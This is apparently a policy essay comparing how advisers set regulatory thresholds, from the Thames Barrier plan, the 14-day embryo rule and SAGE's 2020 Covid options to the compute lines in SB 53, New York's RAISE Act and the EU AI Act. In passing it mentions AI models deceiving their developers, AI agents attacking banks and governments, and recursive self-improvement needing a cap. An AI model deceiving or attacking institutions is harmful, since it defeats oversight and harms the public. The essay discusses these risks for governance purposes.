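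Still, the plan may be running late. In August 2026 officials told the Financial Times that the Barrier could need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, reports their estimates that a replacement would cost at least £20 billion and could take up to 30 years to build. If it did take 30 years, work would have to begin between 2020 and 2030, but the plan allows until 2040 to choose a design. In e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, a critic named Cloke complains of a "wait-and-see attitude" and notes that the present Barrier took 31 years to complete after the flood of 1953. In the same article, the agency says a decision by 2040 leaves enough time to have a barrier working by 2070, but that would be too late if London needs one in 2055.

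So a trigger has to allow for the time the response takes as well as the danger. Acting on it is also easier for a body that controls whatever needs changing. An Environment Agency press release quotes an adviser saying that the agency owns just 12% of the estuary's flood defences. When a wall needs raising, the agency may have to persuade the owner to raise it.

### Objections to the maps

Both methods take a lot of work. Large environmental assessments need hundreds of researchers and several years, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that mapping pathways properly is an "immense and time-consuming effort". An AI assessment on that schedule would describe models that nobody uses any more. Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept that rough estimates and plausible assumptions can help, so advisers could publish a crude map within weeks and improve it later. To work that fast, they would probably have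 to cut consultation, which is slow but which Edenhofer and Kowarsch's method relies on to find goals that the researchers have missed.

Selecting the pathways also gives researchers the same power over the agenda that critics objected to at the Office of Technology Assessment. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". They propose letting politicians and other affected people help choose the pathways, and including pathways that reflect rival political views. This is sensible, but AI companies can send more experts to more meetings than anyone else. Adaptive plans have a less visible version of the problem. A route that fails the minimum standard never appears on the map, so the people who set the standard remove some options before any politician sees the map.

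The most damaging criticism concerns carbon removal. Many of the low-emission scenarios in the 2014 IPCC assessment relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, in which power stations burn plants that have absorbed carbon dioxide from the air, then capture the gas and bury it. Nobody had shown that this could work at close to the scale in the models. Kevin Anderson, Oliver Geden and others argued that modellers were telling politicians what they wanted to hear, that their targets were still within reach despite years of inaction. Several governments have since put the technology into their plans. Its presence in so many respectable scenarios made it look like a normal option, although the IPCC had not recommended it.

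Defenders can fairly answer that assessments are supposed to include unfamiliar pathways, and that leaving this one out would also have been a political choice. But the economic models also favoured pathways with low estimated costs, and critics say more radical ones, such as giving up economic growth as a goal, got little attention. A better assessment would have clearly marked which pathways depended on the unproven technology and shown them beside some that did not. A comparable option for AI is a pause that ends when researchers can reliably detect deception in a model. Nobody can say when that will be possible, and a legislator who sees the pause on a list of options might assume that it will end within a year or two.

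It is also hard to prove that adaptive planning works better than the alternatives. Haasnoot and colleagues cite earlier researchers who pointed out that watching one plan unfold proves little unless a competing plan runs in parallel. London cannot run two plans on the same estuary at once, so the improvements to its plan are only encouraging evidence for the adaptive approach.

### An illustrative map for frontier AI

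The illustrative table below combines the two kinds of pathway for AI, using simplified options and invented triggers. It assumes a legislature that wants to find dangerous models early and be able to stop them, without burdening harmless research more than necessary.

| Option | Likely consequences | What would prompt a switch |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporting duty:** developers report large training runs and test results to a regulator | Cheap and quick to introduce. Gives outsiders evidence but stops nothing, and depends on honest reports | Reports show a dangerous ability, or inspectors find that a developer hid one. Move to a capability threshold |
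| **Compute threshold:** safety duties apply to models that use more than 10^26 operations | Developers know before training whether the law covers them. Misses strong models that need less compute | Models below the line match those above it on agreed tests. Lower the line or move to a capability threshold |
| **Capability threshold:** safety duties apply once a model passes set tests | Follows the danger more closely, but only once there is a model to test. Developers may dispute or game the tests | A model reaches a dangerous level and testers can defeat every available safeguard. Move to a pause |
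| **Pause:** developers stop training above a set level | Gives time for safety work. Delays useful products, and developers abroad may continue | Safeguards hold up in independent tests. Return to a capability threshold. If developers abroad catch up first, reconsider the goal |

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models fell below 10^26 operations, so the trigger in the second row may already have been met. If a legislature wants to cover the most capable models, a compute threshold at that value could be out of date before the law takes effect. It might still be useful as an easily applied first filter alongside another measure.

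A reporting duty probably has to come early whichever route a legislature prefers, since people outside the companies can't observe most of the signposts without it. The later options need preparation too. A regulator that starts hiring testers only after a model has shown a dangerous ability is like an agency that starts looking for land when the old barrier is failing. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a pause can't recall the copies, so a legislature that wants to keep the option of an effective pause has to settle its rules on open release before the model comes out.

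## One limit for embryo research, several options for a pandemic

Legislators sometimes want a single number rather than a set of options. In 1984 a British committee recommended a 14-day limit on research on human embryos, and Parliament made it law. In September 2020 government scientists gave British ministers a shortlist of measures against Covid-19, and ministers at first adopted only one. This contrast is limited evidence for recommending a single number, because the committee had advantages that the scientists lacked and that advisers on frontier AI mostly lack too.

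### Why 14 days

In 1978 a woman in England gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The technique left laboratories with embryos that nobody would transfer to a womb, and British law had never dealt with these. In 1982 the government set up a committee of 16, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and a developmental biologist.

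The *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (Warnock, 1984) explains that the committee asked how people ought to treat an embryo rather than when a person begins, because any answer to the second question mixes facts with moral judgements. The majority thought the law should give embryos some protection but allow research under licence, up to a time limit.

On day 14 or 15 after fertilisation, the part of the embryo that may become a baby is a flat disc, and cells heap up at one end of it to form the primitive streak. Sometimes two streaks form, which can lead to identical twins, but twinning cannot happen after this stage. The committee therefore treated the streak as the start of an individual's development. It set the limit slightly earlier, at 14 days, not counting any time the embryo spent frozen, and wanted to make it a crime to exceed that limit.

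The committee knew that biology did not require this number. Development is continuous, and no single stage stood out as the point where research had to stop. The people and organisations that gave evidence had proposed several limits:

| Limit after fertilisation | What happens around then | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Day 6 | The embryo starts to attach to the womb | Some of the groups that gave evidence |
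| Days 11 to 13 | The embryo finishes attaching | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| Day 14 | The primitive streak is about to form | British Medical Association |
| Day 17 | The nervous system starts to develop | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| A few days before day 22 | The tube that becomes the spinal cord has not begun to close, so the embryo cannot feel pain | People who judged research only by its balance of benefit and harm |

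The committee still thought that "some precise decision must be taken" to calm the public. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes a more practical reason that Warnock gave later, that everyone can count up to 14 and keep records. An inspector can enforce the limit without any view on what an embryo is. The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* traces the number to an earlier American government report, from 1979, though the limit never became law in the United States.

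Seven of the 16 members dissented on research, and the other nine supported the whole recommendation. Three of the dissenters opposed all embryo research, arguing that nobody should create something that could become a person and then destroy it. They also predicted that any limit would be loosened over time, and noted that some people were already asking for more than 14 days. The other four dissenters accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment, but not on embryos created for research. In Pielke's terms, the committee was an issue advocate, but a very open one, because it set out the opposing arguments at length and printed the dissents. Members of Parliament therefore received good reasons to reject the 14-day limit along with the recommendation to adopt it.

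Parliament took six years to act. In a 1987 white paper, the government promised it a choice between two clauses, one banning embryo research and one allowing it under licence. Parliament chose the second in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Researchers have to stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Legislators therefore had two options on whether to allow the research, but a single number for when it had to stop. A law on AI thresholds could likewise be drafted with options on whether to allow an activity and a single number for its limit.

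### Why the limit lasted, and who wants to move it

The limit lasted partly because, for about 30 years, it placed almost no restriction on what scientists could actually do. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out that until recently nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for 14 days. Researchers reached 13 days only in 2016, and the Progress Educational Trust's *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* describes that result as reopening the debate.

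It probably also helped that people could support the limit for different reasons, including wrong ones. A critic in the Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos* considers twinning an odd basis for the rule, because an embryo in a research dish will never become even one individual. The critic also says that many people wrongly think the nervous system appears at day 14.

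Laboratories in many countries follow the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research. In 2021 the society removed research beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work, but it set no new limit and called for public discussion first. The British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), went further in late 2024 and proposed a limit of 28 days. Supporters hope to learn more about miscarriage, heart defects and spina bifida, according to Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?*. The proposed limit also has a visible marker, the closure of the tube that forms the central nervous system, as Briefly's *Human embryo research* explains. It is later than any of the dated limits that Warnock's committee considered.

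In *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson acknowledges that some people oppose all embryo research and that others want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before getting extra time. Public opinion is unclear. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* reports broad support for an extension among participants in one study, while the campaign group Right To Life UK accuses the HFEA of ignoring overwhelming opposition to looser safeguards on embryo experiments.

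The limit was still fourteen days when the Nuffield Council prepared a briefing for a debate in June 2026. The council has been running its own review, which includes a citizens' summit, and in *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research* it promised a final report by the middle of the year. Because the limit is in the statute, the HFEA cannot change it without Parliament. This has prevented the gradual erosion that the three dissenters feared, but it also means Britain has spent ten years discussing a change.

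### The shortlist of September 2020

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gives the British government scientific advice in a crisis. In September 2020, it advised ministers, not legislators. The government published the minutes three weeks after the meeting, so Parliament could not use them while the decision was most urgent.

On 17 September, according to *SAGE 57 minutes* (2020), each infected person was passing the virus to between 1.1 and 1.4 others. An epidemic shrinks only when this number, called R, is below 1, and SAGE thought that no single measure was likely to achieve that. Four days later, in *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020), it listed five measures for ministers to consider introducing immediately:

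- a "circuit breaker", meaning a short lockdown
- advice to work from home for everyone who could
- a ban on meeting other households inside the home, with an exception for support bubbles
- closure of bars, restaurants, cafes, indoor gyms and services such as hairdressers
- online teaching at universities and colleges unless face-to-face teaching was essential

The supporting paper, the UK government's *Summary of the effectiveness and harms of different non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), estimated that the epidemic was growing by 2% to 7% a day. It gave the doubling time as 10 to 20 days, although growth of 2% a day means doubling in about 35. The latest data suggested a doubling time of only 7 or 8 days. At that rate, hospitals could be admitting 3,000 Covid patients a day by the end of October, as many as at the peak in April. Admissions keep rising for two or three weeks after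 R falls below 1, so ministers had about ten days, until the start of October, to stop the growth.

The circuit breaker would last two or three weeks, with rules about as strict as those of late May. If infections fell for two weeks as fast as they had been rising, they would return to their level two weeks before the circuit breaker began. Without it, they would have grown for those two weeks, so the circuit breaker would delay the epidemic by about 28 days. If people then went back to their earlier behaviour, infections would grow again from the lower level, and the government might need another circuit breaker.

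Ministers were supposed to combine these options rather than choose just one, but the paper warned against adding up their estimated effects. So a minister who wanted to keep restaurants open could not look up what the other four measures would achieve together. A separate analysis of economic costs was still under way. An outside expert told the Science Media Centre that it was very hard to see how strong the evidence was for each measure, and SAGE itself described the evidence as generally weak.

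On 22 September the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, announced the advice to work from home and told pubs to close at 10 pm, but he did not order a circuit breaker. SAGE then warned that hospital admissions could exceed the government's worst-case plans, according to minutes released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). In October Johnson introduced three tiers of local restrictions instead, according to The Week's *Revealed*. One of his ministers, Robert Jenrick, told reporters that the government had balanced its action against the effect on the economy, according to BBC News' *Covid*. England entered a second national lockdown on 5 November.

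People even disagreed about whether SAGE had recommended the circuit breaker. In its minutes, SAGE asked ministers to consider it along with four other measures, but the BBC reported that the experts thought it was the best way to control cases. A closing submission to the Inquiry defended SAGE by saying its job was to advise decision-makers, not to tell them what to do. SAGE did leave the choice of measures open, but it was not neutral about doing nothing. The supporting paper warned of "catastrophic consequences" if the government did not act.

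### What the Inquiry found

A circuit breaker in late September or early October could have made the November lockdown shorter or even unnecessary, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. The Inquiry's chair said in a 2025 statement that by the autumn scientists understood the virus better, data reached the government more easily and ministers had ample warning, and the Inquiry did not blame late advice. Ministers are free to reject scientific advice, but they need to understand their reasons and the consequences, according to the Inquiry's summary as reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). Johnson kept changing his mind. He has called the Inquiry's report "muddled", according to Newswav's *Johnson says Covid inquiry that criticised chaos in his government muddled*. There is no way to test what a circuit breaker would have done that autumn.

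Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, concluded that SAGE had worked well but that the government had not clearly told the scientists its aims. This affected which options they studied. John Edmunds, a disease modeller, told the Inquiry that his group had been slow to examine a lockdown in March 2020 because it was unclear whether politicians would accept one. AI advisers could make the same mistake by leaving a pause off their list because they assume no legislature would vote for it.

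SAGE's minutes also recorded one agreed view and left out dissent. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who took part in SAGE's modelling group, thought this gave policymakers too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer at the time, argued that a prime minister given several opinions would just ask which one to believe and end up relying on one person. Hallett mostly agreed with Van-Tam. The search for consensus delayed advice by two days at most, and Hallett thought the result was worth it. But Hallett wanted future minutes to state how confident the group was, and asked advisers to provide a "menu of options". The UK government replied in March 2026 that decision-makers do need a range of options.

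Giving a decision-maker several options helps little if they can't understand them. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in a private note in July 2020 that Johnson "just couldn't get" the idea of doubling times. Two months later, the case for acting immediately depended on a doubling time.

A single recommendation might not have done better. Advisers in Northern Ireland called for six weeks of restrictions, and its divided government agreed to four. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" did not begin until 23 October.

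### Which conditions hold for AI

| Condition | Embryo research | Covid-19 in September 2020 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Laboratories took about 30 years to approach the limit | Infections could double in a week | Models and training methods change within months |
| Can outsiders check the line? | Yes, by counting days in the records | Partly, but test results and admissions lag behind infections | Partly for compute, less easily for capabilities |
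| Who holds the data? | Licensed laboratories that the regulator inspects | Mostly public bodies | Mostly the developers |
| Cost of delay | Small enough for Parliament to take six years | Serious within weeks | Disputed, but nobody can recall a model's weights after their release |

The 14-day limit relies on human embryos developing on much the same timetable, so an embryo's age in days shows how far it has developed, whether in 1984 or now. Training compute has no such fixed relation to what a model can do. An inspector might check a limit of 10^26 operations almost as reliably as a limit of 14 days and still miss dangerous models.

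AI develops at a pace closer to that of the pandemic than of embryo research, but advisers on AI know less than SAGE did. SAGE had seen one lockdown work and could roughly estimate what another would achieve. No country has tried a mandatory pause on frontier AI, and the companies hold most of the evidence that would help predict its effects. A list of options for AI is therefore likely to have large gaps, which advisers should mark rather than fill with confident guesses.

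Legislators also work more slowly than ministers. Johnson could impose an earlier closing time on pubs within days, while a new statute usually takes months at best. If a legislature wants to be able to respond to a dangerous model within weeks, it has to approve the options beforehand and let an official choose among them, perhaps at trigger points like those in the Thames plan. The Inquiry recommended time limits on emergency powers and regular government reports on their use, and an AI law could include both.

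A fixed line could still work for some AI activities if legislators drew it early enough. Warnock's committee wanted to make it a crime to place a human embryo in the womb of another species, although nothing suggested that such a pregnancy was likely to succeed. A ban like that is easy to understand, and nobody has yet invested in the activity it forbids. It is probably too late for such a ban on automated AI research, because the leading developers already use their models to help build new ones.

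## California's expert report and the 10^26 line

The most widely used number in American AI law, 10^26 training operations, has much less reasoning behind it than the 14-day limit, which Warnock's committee explained at length. It began as a stopgap in a presidential order, and three states have since written it into law, although the expert group that advised California on thresholds deliberately recommended no number.

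### A stopgap becomes a standard

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model they were training with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected it from theft and how it did in safety tests. The order directed the Commerce Secretary to define and update the technical conditions for this duty, and the 10^26 line applied only until the Secretary had defined them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any replacement threshold took effect.

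The order gave no reason for the number. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues on how governments might define dangerous models, had used 10^26 as an example a few months earlier. They argued that models trained with more compute tend to have broader and stronger abilities, so a model above some amount might be dangerous even if nobody could say exactly how. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the strongest model then on the market, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the line also had the practical advantage of covering the next generation while leaving existing products alone. The order set the line a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, so its drafters evidently did not think that danger began at the same amount of compute for every kind of model.

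In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener used the same number in SB 1047, a bill that covered models costing more than $100 million and taking more than 10^26 operations to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill would have required developers to have strong cybersecurity and the ability to shut the whole system down before training began. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and required them to hire an outside auditor. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first offence and 30% for later ones.

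Prominent researchers disagreed about the bill. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell joined the law professor Lawrence Lessig in a public letter that called the bill a bare minimum. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* that it would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models, which would discourage open release and hurt universities and small firms. Her objection would have applied equally to a threshold of 10^25 or 10^27. Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, criticized the threshold itself in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

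Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also considered the bill too broad, since it applied strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. He further objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

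The point about smaller models is correct, but it justifies adding another test, not dropping the one for large models. The complaint about basic tasks would better suit a law on hiring or lending than one on catastrophic misuse, where the worry is that someone will use a general-purpose model in a way its developer never intended. A year later Newsom signed a law with the same 10^26 line and much lighter duties, so the duties were probably a larger obstacle than the size threshold, despite the objections to it in his message.

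### What the working group was willing to say

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked three people to report on how California should govern generative AI: Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were lead writers of the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Bengio and Lessig, who had supported the bill, were among 24 outside reviewers of the draft. All the contributors wrote as individual scholars, not for their institutions. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, which shows how few people have this expertise but is not evidence that his earlier advice was slanted.

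The group understood its mandate to be frontier models and said at the outset that it would not argue for or against any particular bill. It promised outsiders a way to respond, possibly including workshops and written comments (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2024). It published a draft of its report on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

More than a hundred comments arrived between the draft and the final report, from companies, academics, campaign groups and private citizens. Most favoured more transparency and independent oversight, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. Campaign groups wanted more on lost jobs, surveillance and fairness, while companies wanted clear standards and warned against discouraging open-source work. The final report still left out AI's effects on work, which it treated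 as outside the governor's request. It added newer evidence of danger, such as OpenAI's o3 outperforming 94% of expert virologists on a test. It also took a harder line than the draft against deciding whom to regulate by training compute alone, according to a news article, *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*.

The group compared thresholds based on the developer, the training resources, the model's capabilities and its reach. It judged them by how early anyone can determine whether a model is covered, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute thresholds do well on all three criteria, but capability thresholds do poorly on the first, and the science of testing capabilities is immature.

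A threshold can meet all of these practical criteria and still cover the wrong models. The group therefore advised legislators to decide a rule's purpose before choosing its threshold. A rule that makes developers publish information can reasonably cover many models, since each mistake does little harm. One that requires expensive outside audits needs a narrower scope. For this reason, the group rejected a single threshold for every purpose and pointed instead to the European Union's law, which starts from a compute threshold but lets the regulator consider other evidence.

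Recent technical changes also made the group wary of setting a numerical threshold. Since the veto, developers had begun to get better results by letting models compute for longer while answering a question, and a count of training operations does not include that compute. The Chinese model R1 had shown that the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling.

In comments titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, agreed that different policies need different criteria for inclusion. A law against algorithmic discrimination, for example, concerns a different set of systems and companies. They defended numerical thresholds as useful, but thought them especially likely to become obsolete because of better chips, more efficient algorithms and distillation, in which a small model learns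 from the outputs of a larger one. The institute published the comments as the lawyers' own views. *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) collected separate comments from their colleagues on liability and insurance.

The group largely acted as what Pielke calls an honest broker, giving legislators a way to think about thresholds and leaving the decision to them. But Wiener needed a specific figure for his bill, and he already had one.

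### SB 53 keeps the number

Wiener's new bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took several ideas from the working group, including published safety information, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It also defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by moving some of the training to those stages.

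A revenue test then divides developers into two groups. An earlier amendment had set the threshold at $100 million a year to avoid overburdening small startups, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators later raised it to $500 million to answer opponents. Developers above the threshold must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report their risk assessments for each new frontier model. Developers below it publish much less, mainly a contact address, the release date and the model's intended uses, though they too must report serious incidents. Most of the law's duties therefore apply only to developers that meet both tests, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out. Outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded the compute line at the time.

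Revenue is easy to check, but it is a weak indicator of danger. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet could train an enormous model and be subject only to the lighter duties.

Legislators also changed who could move the line.

| Measure | What it covered | Who could change the line |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | Models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | The Commerce Secretary |
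| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | A new state board, by regulation |
| SB 53, mid-2025 draft | Developers above a compute line with over $100 million in revenue | The Attorney General, by regulation |
| SB 53 as passed | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | The Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

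The working group had asked for a mechanism that could change both the number and the quantity it measures. SB 53's mechanism can only give advice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls this adaptable while noting that the Legislature has to adopt every update. There is a decent democratic argument for requiring legislative approval, since moving the line changes who bears legal duties. But it also means that changing the number now takes a new statute, even though the number was chosen as a stopgap and one official could have replaced it.

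The department's instructions closely follow the working group's criteria. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also consult academics, companies and the open-source community, and match any federal definition that fits the law's purpose. The Assembly committee expected that the department might recommend a test based on capability. But the listed factors mostly favour compute, and they do not include how well a definition tracks danger. A conscientious official could easily conclude from them that the present kind of threshold is the best available.

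### The advice so far

The department must deliver its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It took public input until June 2026. As of August, the state's register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filing.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a follow-up to the California report with some of the same authors, treats the question of which companies to cover as open. It defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and argues that the law should not be the last on the subject.

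A week later, on 18 November, the state published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who had also reviewed the 2025 draft. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set mandatory safety standards and require independent testing from training onwards. It should also be able to order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The recommendations are open issue advocacy, and they came in a year when AI agents had attacked banks and governments.

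One proposal would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This would directly measure the activity that worries the experts, whereas the size of a training run is only indirect evidence of it. Legislators can introduce bills on these proposals from 7 December.

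New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses the 10^26 line. To address one way around a compute line, the version the legislature passed that June also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. That version had higher penalties than SB 53, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows. The act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028 under its own law, according to Tam's *United States*.

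Illinois also chose 10^26. The three laws reach any major developer whose models people in those states can use, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes them as effectively a national standard. A shared threshold lets a company work out once whether it is covered. It also gives each state a reason not to change the threshold first, even if there is good evidence for a change.

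### How fast the line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If it takes 10^26 operations to reach some level of ability today, then after *t* years it takes

10^26 ÷ 6^*t*.

The requirement falls to a tenth when 6^*t* = 10, so *t* = log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months. After three years it has fallen by a factor of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, to about 4.6 × 10^23. The result depends heavily on the rate, so the table also shows a slower and a faster rate.

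| Years later | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain | Tenfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 10^23 |

Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025, and the department's first advice is due 15 months later. If compute efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could by then match a model that was at the 10^26 threshold when the law passed, using about a tenth of the compute. The Legislature would still have to debate the advice and pass a bill. Even if it then updated the threshold every year, the number would be six times too high just before each update.

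The calculation assumes that the gain is steady, that it applies equally to all abilities and model sizes, and that all developers know the same methods. None of these assumptions is quite true. GPT-3 was trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 operations. If efficiency had grown sixfold a year for three years from October 2023, when Biden signed the order, a training run not much larger than GPT-3's could now match one that used 10^26 operations then. That is hard to believe for every kind of task, and some improvements probably help only large models. Companies also keep their best methods secret, so a newcomer may lag by a year or more. But the estimate covers only training, and a developer can add ability afterwards by letting the model compute for longer on each answer.

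So 4.6 × 10^23 is better read as a rough indication than as a proposed new threshold, though the direction, downward from 10^26, is not in much doubt. Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model below that line, however capable it is.

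More models also cross the 10^26 line each year as chips get cheaper and companies spend more. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that the law could gradually extend to developers nowhere near the frontier. Mondaq cites projections that the number of models above the line will rise from a handful in mid-2026 to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

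These two kinds of ageing call for opposite corrections. Legislators would have to lower the line to keep covering every model with a given dangerous ability, but raise it to keep covering only the few most advanced models. SB 53 requires the department to keep the definition on models "at the frontier", which favours raising the line. But the law's purpose is to prevent catastrophes, and the Assembly committee observed that the compute needed for a model capable of causing one may fall, which favours lowering it. The department cannot settle by measurement whether the law is about the leading models or the dangerous ones. A legislator has to decide that, and an adviser would do well to present it as a choice, with a threshold for each option.

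### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds have a good reply to much of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute should serve only as an initial filter, which picks out models for closer examination and does not decide what safety measures they need. Such a filter doesn't depend on the assumption that 10^26 operations make a model dangerous. It only has to be easy to apply and available early, and no other measure meets both requirements as well.

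A threshold used as a first filter should be low enough to miss few dangerous models, because the law won't require anyone to test the ones it misses. Later tests can clear the harmless models it catches, but its initial requirements should be light because it will cover many of them. SB 53 sets a high threshold and narrows its coverage further with a revenue test. Its duties are light enough that a much lower threshold might have been tolerable, at least for the short transparency report, which large developers largely produce anyway.

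The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the present design, though it too argues that the law's value depends on California updating its definition of the frontier. A low threshold would cover universities and small companies, and every form they had to fill in would be a burden. Legislators could limit that burden by requiring only a short notice and a standard set of tests above, say, 10^24 operations, and reserving frameworks and audits for models that do worryingly well on the tests. The law would then depend much more on the tests, which developers still mostly run themselves.

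## The European Union's 10^25 line and its scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act sets its compute line at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the line in California's SB 53. The line works as a presumption, which a developer can dispute for a model above it. The regulator can also designate a model below the line, whereas SB 53 gives California no way to cover a dangerous model below its own. The Act also lets a panel of 60 scientists ask the regulator to examine a particular model.

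### How negotiators arrived at 10^25

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, amend and adopt them. The Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI by its use, such as in hiring or policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, Parliament voted in June 2023 to put duties on every developer of such models, whatever their size. Spain, which chaired the Council that autumn, suggested heavier duties for "very capable" models. In November, the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead.

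Some of the advice came from people with a stake in where the threshold was set. The French government had just set up a committee on generative AI whose members included Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Academics and campaign groups published rival proposals for dividing models into tiers. The final talks were private and the Act contains no derivation of the number, so it is hard to tell whose advice the number was based on.

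The deal of December 2023 put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on models with "systemic risk", which it identified by their compute. The Commission later explained that the 10^25 line captured OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The EU's line was just below the best existing models, whereas the American order of two months earlier had set its line above them. The EU's number reflects where the frontier was in late 2023, and nobody had shown that danger began there. Legislators therefore described it in the preamble as an initial threshold, which the Commission should adjust as algorithms and chips improve.

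### What happens when a model crosses the line

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its abilities or impact are equivalent. Abilities are hard to measure, so the law presumes a model is this capable once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

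The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. For some models, outsiders can check the calculation. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. Most leading developers no longer publish these figures, so the Commission depends on their own counts.

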